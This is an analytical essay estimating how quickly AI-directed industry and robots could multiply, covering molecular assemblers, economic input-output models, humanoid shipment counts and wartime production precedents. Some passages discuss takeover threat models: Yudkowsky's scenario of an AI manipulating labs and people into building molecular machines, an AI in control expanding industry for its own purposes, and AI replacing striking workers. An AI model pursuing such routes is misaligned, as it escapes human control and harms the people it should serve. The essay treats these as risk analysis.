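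Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said that a chemical reaction depends on perhaps a dozen nearby atoms as well as the ones that bond. An assembler would need a finger to control each of these atoms, but the fingers, made of atoms themselves, would not all fit. Atoms would also stick to the fingers when the assembler had to release them.

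Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, bring molecules together precisely enough to control a reaction without gripping every atom. In a 2003 debate with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that life's water-based chemistry doesn't produce steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry assemblers would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that rigid machinery could hold molecules in position without liquid, and cited the calculations in his book *Nanosystems* (1992).

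Ribosomes are good evidence that something so small can build to a plan. But they do little to answer Smalley's question about chemistry, because they make only proteins, and Drexler's calculations were not a substitute for an experiment. The US National Academies took roughly this view in *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 report that Congress had requested. The report found that scientists could calculate how assemblers might perform in theory, but that the speeds, error rates and efficiency they would eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It did not call assemblers impossible, and it recommended funding research that could link the theory to experimental demonstrations.

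Artificial molecular machines are still far from what Drexler described. In 2013, chemists in Manchester made one that joined amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to form each bond, whereas a ribosome forms 15 to 20 a second.

In a 2008 chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky used Drexler's idea to argue that a superintelligence would not have to wait for people to build it robots. In his example, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories, and gets someone to mix them. The mixture forms primitive molecular machines, which build better ones. He thought the process could conceivably take about a week.

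The first step in Yudkowsky's example, solving protein folding, has largely happened. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with nearly the accuracy of laboratory measurements. No molecular factories have followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold was not a superintelligence and nobody tried to use it to design a factory. But it suggests that protein folding was one of the easier steps, and that most of the difficulty lies in designing many molecules that work together.

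### How fast living things multiply

Bacteria show that microscopic self-copying machines are possible, whether or not Smalley's objections can be answered. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses living things to estimate how fast machines might eventually multiply. Forethought expects AI-directed human workers to come first, then robot factories that initially double in about a year, and finally nanotechnology. Smaller things can generally multiply faster, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume for absorbing material. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought thinks they may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so it looks at animals with brains. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought estimates that the shortest doubling time for machines is likely to be days or weeks.

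The comparison proves that complicated moving bodies can multiply this quickly, but not that machines could do so starting from rock. Fruit flies live on yeast and rotting fruit, and rats eat grain, so they get most of the complicated molecules they need ready-made from other organisms. Engineers would say their closure is low. Plants are a fairer comparison. The fastest duckweeds, which are tiny floating plants, can double in less than two days with little more than water, minerals, air and light. But they don't make motors or computers, and nobody knows how to give a duckweed or a fruit fly instructions for building them.

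Leaves and solar panels also differ in how quickly they recover the energy used to make them. A leaf is thin and takes little energy to grow, so it can recover that energy within weeks, while a silicon solar panel takes roughly a year. An industry that ran on such panels could not double in much less than a year, however quickly its robots worked, unless it found another source of energy or a way to make panels with much less energy.

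Machines might also come to copy themselves faster than living things do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that evolution can't make a large upfront investment in infrastructure that speeds up copying later. Engineers do this whenever they spend a year building a factory. The speed at which fruit flies reproduce is therefore not a hard limit for machines, though engineers may never reach it.

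Biologists are still a long way from designing a living machine from scratch. In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut a bacterium's genome down to 473 genes, close to the minimum it needed to grow, but did not know what 149 of those genes did.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly a superintelligence could close gaps like this. Cotra finds it hard to give the microscopic route a very low probability, since systems far more intelligent than the best scientists might discover radically new technology quickly. Lee thinks they would probably succeed, perhaps after decades, and compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building an artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and can land on a branch.

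The National Academies' finding gives Cotra some support, because if nobody can predict what molecular machines will be able to do, there are no good grounds for calling them nearly impossible. But the finding is no reason to expect them soon. Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching delivery robots and self-driving cars, which take years to manufacture in large numbers and may be a poor guide to microbes. A laboratory can grow a bacterial culture overnight, so an AI could learn from its mistakes much faster in biology than in chipmaking. Even so, a microbe that copied itself every hour could keep an AI running only if it could also make computers or the machines that make them.

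## Economic models of how fast robots could multiply

Another way to estimate how quickly robots could multiply is to calculate how long today's industry would take to produce as much equipment as it already has. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried this for Forethought in May 2025, and Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did it in far more detail in 2026. Both estimates were roughly one doubling a year. They assume that machines can already do every job involved, so they only estimate how fast the change would happen once it began.

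### Why robots would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion, because cognitive work is easier to automate than physical work. The internet has plenty of writing and code for AI to learn from, but few records of how a skilled mechanic's hands move. Software can also be copied instantly, while robots have to be built.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to be slower. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less. Together, these trends multiply what a dollar of AI can do by at least 2.8 each year. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, which multiplies it by between 1.2 and 2 each year. New AI software can also help develop its successor as soon as it is ready,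 while better robots must first be built in a factory.

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson thinks automated research would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one. At recent rates of progress, 10 million digital workers would become 270 million in that year without any more chips. If robots doubled once a year, a million would become two million in the same period.

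So many digital workers would soon run short of useful desk work. 80,000 Hours imagines a point at which everyone has 100 PhDs checking each tiny decision and another chip would earn less than it cost. Robots would then be the most profitable thing to build.

The lag would be shorter if the robots already existed. One reader of Forethought's post pointed out that Tesla has plenty of cars on the road and lacks only the software to make them fully autonomous. The same is true of many drones. A new superintelligence could use such machines for deliveries almost at once, but hardly any of them could do repairs such as replacing a pump.

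### Ten times the output from human workers

Until there were enough robots, a superintelligence would need people to do physical work, as in the *AI 2027* story. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before human limits prevented further gains. The best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as average ones, and AI coaching could bring most people close to the best. AI could also run firms better, and the number of manual workers might double as office jobs disappeared. If coaching tripled each worker's output and the workforce doubled, output would rise sixfold, and better management would have to raise it by another two-thirds to reach tenfold.

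Readers questioned these factors. David Manheim thought the estimate of individual productivity might be much too low because it ignores the possibility that a few workers are many times more productive than the rest. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that studies usually find such extreme differences only in elite knowledge work. Another reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, since many office workers would rather live on state support than take a factory job. If that workforce didn't grow at all, the tenfold increase would become fivefold.

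A more serious problem is that these workers would need materials and power. Making ten times as much steel takes roughly ten times as much ore and energy, however well an AI directs the steelworkers. In Binder's model, electricity output would take about four years to double once. A tenfold increase is a reasonable guess for how much more work people could do, but physical output would take much longer to rise that far.

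### Estimating the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial robot doubling time in two ways. One is to divide the value of an industry's capital, such as buildings and machines, by the value the industry adds each year (its sales minus what it pays for materials and services). American manufacturers have several trillion dollars of capital and add about half that much value a year, so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth.

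Adjustments reduce the two-year estimate to about a year. The largest is probably for the many factories that stand idle at night and on weekends. If robots ran them around the clock and doubled their output, the estimate would halve. Other adjustments lengthen it, because machines wear out and the mines and power stations that supply the factories also have to grow.

The other method divides the cost of a robot by the value of the work it does in a year. A $100,000 robot that works 8,000 hours a year at $30 an hour would do $240,000 worth of work, enough to pay for a second robot in five months. But the second robot would also need tools, a building and electricity. If these cost $140,000 per robot, each additional robot would cost $240,000 in total and take a year to pay for. The price of the work would also fall below $30 an hour as millions of robots became available to do it.

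Binder's figures show that the price of a robot alone can be a misleading guide to how fast a robot economy could grow. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced a $30-an-hour worker day and night would pay for itself in six weeks, but the whole economy in Binder's model takes about a year to double, because everything the robots work with has to double too.

Both of Forethought's ratios are strictly payback times rather than doubling times. If every new machine began work immediately, its output would help to build the next ones, and the stock would double in about 69% (the natural logarithm of 2) of the payback time. A payback time of two years would mean a doubling time of 17 months, and one of five months would mean three and a half months. In practice, new machines take time to install, which cancels some of this gain. Davidson and Hadshar claim only that the doubling time is on the order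 of a year, rather than a month or a decade.

### From a million robots to a billion

Going from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At one doubling a year, this takes ten years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and at that pace ten doublings would take 60 years.

The doublings would probably speed up, since manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. If robots took half as much effort to make, the same factories could build them twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three might take a year each, the next three six months each, the next three three months each, and the tenth six weeks, for a total of about 5.4 years.

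| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Time from one million robots to one billion |
|---|---|
| It never halves | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

They would expect a figure of three if robots improved like the economy as a whole. The figure comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which measured how productivity responds to research effort, and that is slightly different from how costs respond to the number of units made. The same study is the source of a much more extreme figure for computer chips, 0.2 doublings, which a reader questioned. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of chip production cuts costs by 20–30%, so halving them takes two or three doublings.

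A superintelligence might also learn more from each robot than human engineers do. If it learned ten times as much, it would reach any given cost per robot after making a tenth as many robots, which is a little over three fewer doublings of cumulative production.

The acceleration can't go on forever. If the doubling time kept halving after every three doublings, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Limits on energy, materials or production speed would stop it before then, though the speed at which small animals breed suggests that the doubling time might fall to days or weeks first.

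### Binder's input-output model

Binder replaced the single ratio with government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was right to within a couple of percentage points. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

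A simple model economy has just one industry. Its machines are worth $100 and produce $120 of goods a year, of which $50 is used up as materials and $10 replaces worn-out machines. If the economy turns the other $60 into new machines, it grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 14 months here.

In an economy with hundreds of industries, the scarcest product limits growth. Suppose an economy makes three times as much steel as it uses up, but only one and a half times as many machine tools. It can't keep growing by more than 50% per period unless it moves effort from steel to tools. As *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains, the fastest steady growth comes from the mix of activities that makes the lowest ratio of output to use as high as possible. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying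 machine, worked out how to find this mix.

Binder published the full calculations in a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. They cover the 398 industries for which the tables match products to producers, and assume that machines do all the work using 2017 methods. The table below shows his growth rates as doubling times in years. Each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above.

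| Assumption added | At today's working hours | With factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

These times are so short because a fully automated economy could reinvest most of what it makes. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and building many more factories would be of little use because nobody would be free to work in them. An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the calculation more coarsely for 18 rich countries, with broadly similar results.

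The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots takes 1.4% of output and running data centres takes 0.5%. If robots and the computing they need both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with factories running day and night rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Construction and heavy machinery matter more, and machinery would have to grow from 1.1% of American output to 17.1%.

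The last row of the table is the least certain, because it depends on what people want. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Countries that feared one another might reinvest much more. If two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

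### The slow start

Today's economy is poorly equipped for such growth because it has many houses, shops and offices but few machines that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for the fastest way to change this while keeping consumption at its current level. Whatever the economy is eventually meant to produce, the best plan is to expand machinery and metals first, much as a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

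Output of machinery and metals doubles within months in this model. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, take 2.4 years to double if factories run day and night and new equipment can be used as soon as it is paid for. With realistic construction times, they take about four years, and the next doubling takes roughly two more. Power is slow to expand because the economy already produces a lot of it and each new plant needs a lot of equipment.

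In the model, robots start from almost nothing and pass 20 million after about four years, though construction delays might add another two years. Binder assumes that each robot, working around the clock, replaces about four people, so 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people. That would be enough to replace the tens of millions who, by Cotra's guess, now sustain AI. An AI might therefore have enough robots for its own upkeep about four to six years after full automation became possible, while most of the economy was still recognisable, provided that the robots could do every job and were in the right places.

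The starting investment could be small. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of the economy's output into robot factories that reinvest everything they make. If that share is 13%, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1%, which for the United States is around $30 billion a year, output still doubles in about twelve years. This makes it easier to imagine a single company or a small country starting an industrial explosion, although at first its factories would need to buy almost everything from the rest of the world.

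### Copper, oil and construction time

One reader criticized Forethought's post for leaving out the energy and raw materials that robot factories need, whose prices would soar. The reader also said it ignored Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. Binder's model avoids much of this criticism because it includes mines and power stations, which grow along with everything else.

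Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is one of the harder cases. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times as large, they would be digging 0.15% ore and would need about 3.3 times as much equipment for each tonne of metal. Below about 0.1%, the copper is dispersed through ordinary rock, and extracting it might take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium is plentiful and could replace copper in most electrical equipment.

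Building four times today's stock of machines and structures would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in about 1.5 years, and one that ran on nuclear power in about 1.4. A reader objected that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough, and Binder agreed.

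Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In the simplest case, the growth rate g satisfies g = b × e^(−gL), where b is the rate without delays and L is the delay in years. With a six-month delay, an economy that would otherwise double in 10 months takes 14, and one that would otherwise double in 4 months takes more than 7. Delays therefore reduce the gains from better production methods.

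In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that robots would use the methods of 2017 and finds large further gains. Factories without people don't need offices or staff canteens. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in a fast-growing economy almost all of a 30-year machine's output comes too late to matter. They might return to older methods, too. A steel mill in 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel, which is an advantage if robot workers are cheap. Binder's central estimate with such changes is a doubling every four to eight months.

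Energy would then be the main obstacle. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that present-day solar power takes so long to generate the energy used to build it that the doubling time would stay above about 13 months. He also describes much thinner panels that would last only a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, they could take about ten days to generate the energy used to build them, and the system could double in a little over two weeks. Nobody has built such a system, and it uses solar cells that manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. He adds that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, might then limit growth more than energy does.

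### What the dollar figures can hide

All these calculations measure machines in dollars. A dollar bought a definite amount of steel in 2017, so the tables record physical quantities reasonably well when each industry makes one kind of thing. They work less well for an industry like electronics, which makes both simple sensors and the most advanced processors. If sensor output could double in one year but processor output took five, an industry average would hide the shortage of processors.

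A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem about advanced chips, because making more of them requires expanding a very complicated industry that has long waits for equipment. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that producers could make up for long waits by expanding earlier. But he conceded that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside a larger industry. The reader answered that what matters is whether extra money can make such an industry grow that fast, which can't be determined from a table of costs. For example, ASML's lithography machines are a small expense for the world economy, but another company couldn't make them with money alone.

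The main calculation also assumes no foreign trade, so it treats imported equipment, including ASML's machines, as if American industry could produce it by its usual methods. In the language of self-copying machines, the model assumes full closure. It can estimate how fast a complete set of industries would grow, but it is not evidence that robots could run all of them.

Vasco Grilo made a similar criticism when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little information about how likely it was.

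### Whether anyone would want so much growth

Another reader asked why an economy would keep doubling when people can use only so many things: "who is buying a car every other day?" Demand would last for a while, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would, by Binder's estimate, take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. After that, growth might slow unless governments wanted ever more weapons or some other enormous project.

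This limit would apply only while people were in charge. Someone answered the reader by comparing the economy to the computer game *Factorio*, in which a player covers an alien planet with factories without needing the local creatures to buy anything. An AI that had taken control could likewise keep building for its own purposes, and might expand industry faster than people would have chosen to.

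Regulation could also slow growth. Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes that builders never wait for permits, which can now take longer than construction. But a limit would have to be strict to make much difference. The cap in *AI 2040* allows faster growth than an economy using 2017 methods could sustain, so it would constrain such an economy only in the early years, when robot production was growing from almost nothing.

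### When people still have to do some of the work

Most economists expect much slower growth, largely because they expect many tasks to still require people. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University, even rapidly improving machines can't raise output much while production also depends on work that people do about as fast as before. Automation accelerates growth over the next 75 years in the model, but the acceleration adds only 4% to output by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Jones and Tonetti stress that these numbers are very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation will advance, and they consider that estimate the weakest part of the work.

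Other models give results in between. Researchers at RAND estimated that AI agents able to copy themselves could add 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth until 2045. Added to baseline growth of 2% a year, that would double the economy about every 12 years. According to 80,000 Hours, the research group Epoch AI added a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 to a standard growth model and got growth of 30% a year. At that rate the economy doubles every 2.6 years, which is within Binder's range.

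Much of the disagreement is about whether machines will be able to do everything. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the research, concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if research were not automated. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He accepts that they may be right, but calls their prediction "a claim about technology rather than economics."

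The share of work left to people might also shrink as the economy grows. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data that allow machines to take over more tasks. Growth can then accelerate until output becomes infinite in a finite time, even if machines and people need each other at every stage. Infinite output is impossible, so the model can't be right about the later stages. It does give a reason not to assume that the remaining human tasks would stay the same for decades.

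Slow growth would not necessarily keep people in control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* is sceptical of explosive growth but predicts an intelligence explosion. If both views are right, a superintelligence could exist for many years in an economy full of human workers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the tasks that delay the benefits of AI may not delay its dangers. AI has to automate nearly all of these tasks to make the economy grow much faster, but someone who wants to do harm needs to damage only one. An AI superhuman at programming might help a criminal hack the financial system long before it could run a steelworks.

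Binder replies to the economists that a few remaining human tasks would slow growth less than it seems. If production consists of 20 tasks, each employing a twentieth of the workforce, and machines learn to do 19 of them, everyone can move to the last task. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so output can grow twentyfold before workers run short. In Binder's model, this growth would take roughly nine years: about four for the first doubling, two for the second, and three for the rest.

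This works only if people can switch jobs. If the last task were repairing lithography machines and just a quarter of the workforce could learn it, output could grow only fivefold. If nobody new could learn it and every product required it, output couldn't grow at all. Binder's answer is therefore more convincing for tasks like caring for children than for the specialised repairs that chip factories depend on. However, he points out that childcare and most other services don't affect how fast machines can build more machines.

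If one task still needed human workers, they could keep their leverage even if the task barely slowed growth, and their position would improve for a time. When output had doubled, the task would occupy one worker in ten, and an AI might replace strikers with some of the other nine. By the time output had grown twentyfold, the task would occupy every worker, leaving nobody to replace strikers. But the AI would have had about nine years to learn the task itself, and Binder thinks that would probably be long enough.

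## Robot production figures and wartime precedents

Binder's model economy has 20 million robots four to six years after full automation becomes possible. In 2025, the world's factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly manufacturers could expand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière counted factories and parts, whereas Binder worked from the dollar value of machines. The study assumes almost unlimited demand for robots, and that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers would run the expansion.

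### Output in 2025

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The world makes about 50 million robots a year, but most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners, so very few could replace a pump.

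If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds in 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt the humanoid figure, because it is much easier to go from making a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, and that market could become saturated. Smart Analytics Global, a market research firm, thinks this early demand is already close to its limit. But manufacturers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, which could sustain the growth.

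Quadrupeds are a better guide because customers buy them for jobs such as inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell them for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest costs about $1,600. Robotic arms are the oldest kind of robot here, and factories were already making hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. Output then levelled off until China's industrial expansion in the 2010s, so growth in a mature product can speed up again.

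### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Epoch's figure for humanoids in 2025 matches that in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, so Counterpoint's later counts are a fair test of the trend. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, over 60% of them for entertainment, research or collecting training data. According to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the total for 2025, which would mean doubling about every seven months.

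UBTECH accounted for about half of the market's growth in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the average quarter in the first half. Its share of Counterpoint's totals works out at about 1,000 robots in the first six months and 3,200 in the next three. A new series designed to interact with visitors contributed to the increase. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, shipped about 4,600 robots in the third quarter, slightly fewer than its earlier quarterly average.

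Other firms' counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (GDN Online), while the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese manufacturers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). Counts for 2025 range from Omdia's 13,000 (Fortune, 2026) to IDC's 18,000 (CGTN, 2026).

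Some of the difference may come from how each firm defines a humanoid. Counterpoint includes Galbot, which sells a two-armed robot on wheels. But the firms also disagree about individual companies. Counterpoint counts 9,700 AgiBot robots in the half-year, while Smart Analytics Global counts 8,400. These disagreements matter less than they would in a slower market because, at the current pace, output would grow from the lowest half-year count to the highest in about five months.

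IDC (2026) and Smart Analytics Global both forecast production of about half a million humanoids a year in 2030. Third-quarter output was equivalent to 64,000 a year, so reaching that level would take only three more doublings, one about every 16 months. Both firms therefore expect growth to slow sharply. However, recent forecasts have been too low. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 for all of 2026. Chinese manufacturers had shipped more than 32,000 by the end of September, according to Counterpoint.

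### Tesla starts making Optimus

American companies have made very few humanoids. Tesla shipped a few hundred at most in 2025, but in October 2026 it announced that it had started production of its Optimus robot in Fremont, California. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company has installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer".

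One line would then make almost 16 times as many humanoids as the whole world did in the third quarter. But Tesla has not said how many it is making now or set a production target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*). According to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026), Tesla has also postponed customer deliveries until late 2027 because of problems with the robot's hands, durability and AI. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that Musk expects the slowest supplier to determine how fast output grows. Tesla plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks, so a large part of its early output may do no work for anyone.

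Announcements by buyers can be misleading too. Infox.ru wrote that Toyota plans to deploy 400,000 humanoids. According to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026), that number includes other kinds of robots and replacements for existing equipment, and 250,000 of the machines would go to Toyota's partners.

### How production grew in wartime

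These figures don't show how fast manufacturers could expand if robots became good enough to replace most manual workers. For evidence, Denain and Rivière looked at cases where a war suddenly increased demand for a manufactured product. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock, and the last column converts the later factor into a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
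|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |

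In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. A similar shock would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so output would double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for the mature kinds of robot.

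For humanoids, they suppose the shock comes at the end of 2027, when growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, and factories are making about 200,000 robots a year. The wartime multipliers would raise growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. Three years at those rates would bring output to between 9 million and 34 million a year, which they round to 10–30 million. Shipments so far are in line with the starting assumption, since output could reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 if it doubled every ten months from now on.

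Tanks and planes are a reasonable comparison in one respect, because American carmakers built many of them in converted factories, and carmakers could also convert factories to make robots. But wartime governments could order companies to stop making cars and could decide who got the steel, while a peacetime robot boom would have to rely on money. Artillery shells are the closest precedent for that, because Western governments offered contracts for them without taking over the economy. Shell output grew by only 70% a year, although a shell is far simpler than a robot.

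Robots would have an advantage over weapons, however. Demand for tanks collapsed when the war ended, and a company that expects such a collapse has good reason not to build another factory. A robot that replaced a worker would keep earning money, so investors could be more confident, and far more people would want one.

The figure for synthetic rubber is high partly because the United States had hardly any production to begin with, and building the industry still took four years of government spending. Drones for Ukraine are the best example of growth without large factories. Small workshops began making them, and output passed 2 million a year. The table's modest growth factor is for the whole world, and growth in Ukraine was probably much faster.

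### Building the factories

Tesla took eight months to get from breaking ground in Shanghai to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars in eight to ten months. Robot output could not rise far above its existing trend until the new factories opened.

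The number of factories needed is harder to estimate, since nobody yet makes humanoids on a large scale. RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American company Agility Robotics, makes 150 to 500 a year, and the company aims to reach 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it could actually make 6,000 a year, or about 0.09 per square foot, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 factories like Tesla's in Texas.

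They estimate that 40,000 people could build these factories and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them may be much too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean almost 800,000 for 110 million square feet, though Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people for each robot. Even 800,000 is not many for a world industry, so a shortage of assembly workers probably wouldn't hold production back for long.

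### Why gears could run out first

The supply of parts would be a more serious problem. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful enough for robot output to grow a hundredfold, but precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation at the joint, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

Denain and Rivière calculate the maximum number of robots by dividing the world's yearly output of each part by the number of those parts in one robot, then taking the lowest result. Their humanoid has 22 reducers of three types.

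| Type of reducer | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (joints that bear weight, such as thighs) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The cap is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times 2025 output and half of what Tesla wants to make at Fremont alone. If reducers became plentiful, the next limit would be 1.25 million, set by torque sensors and the encoders that measure a joint's position, followed by 1.5 million, set by one type of screw.

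The true cap is lower, because other machines use the same parts. A quadruped needs four planetary reducers, according to Epoch's figures. Denain and Rivière project that factories will be making 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year at the end of 2027. That would require 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, more than the world now makes for all purposes.

More complicated hands would make the shortage worse. The calculation is for a fairly cheap robot with simple hands, and hands as complicated as those of Optimus could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Denain and Rivière answer that warehouses and light industry don't need such hands, and that good software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. Their answer applies less well to an AI that needs robots to repair chipmaking tools.

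Reducers are much easier to make than chips because manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are expanding aggressively. Without any shock, Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a shock, they think it could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million.

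### What factories might make by the end of 2030

Factories and reducers would both take time to build, so companies would spend much of 2028 preparing to make robots. That leaves about two years for rapid growth in humanoid and quadruped production before the end of 2030. The table gives Epoch's estimates of yearly output at that point, if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
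|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

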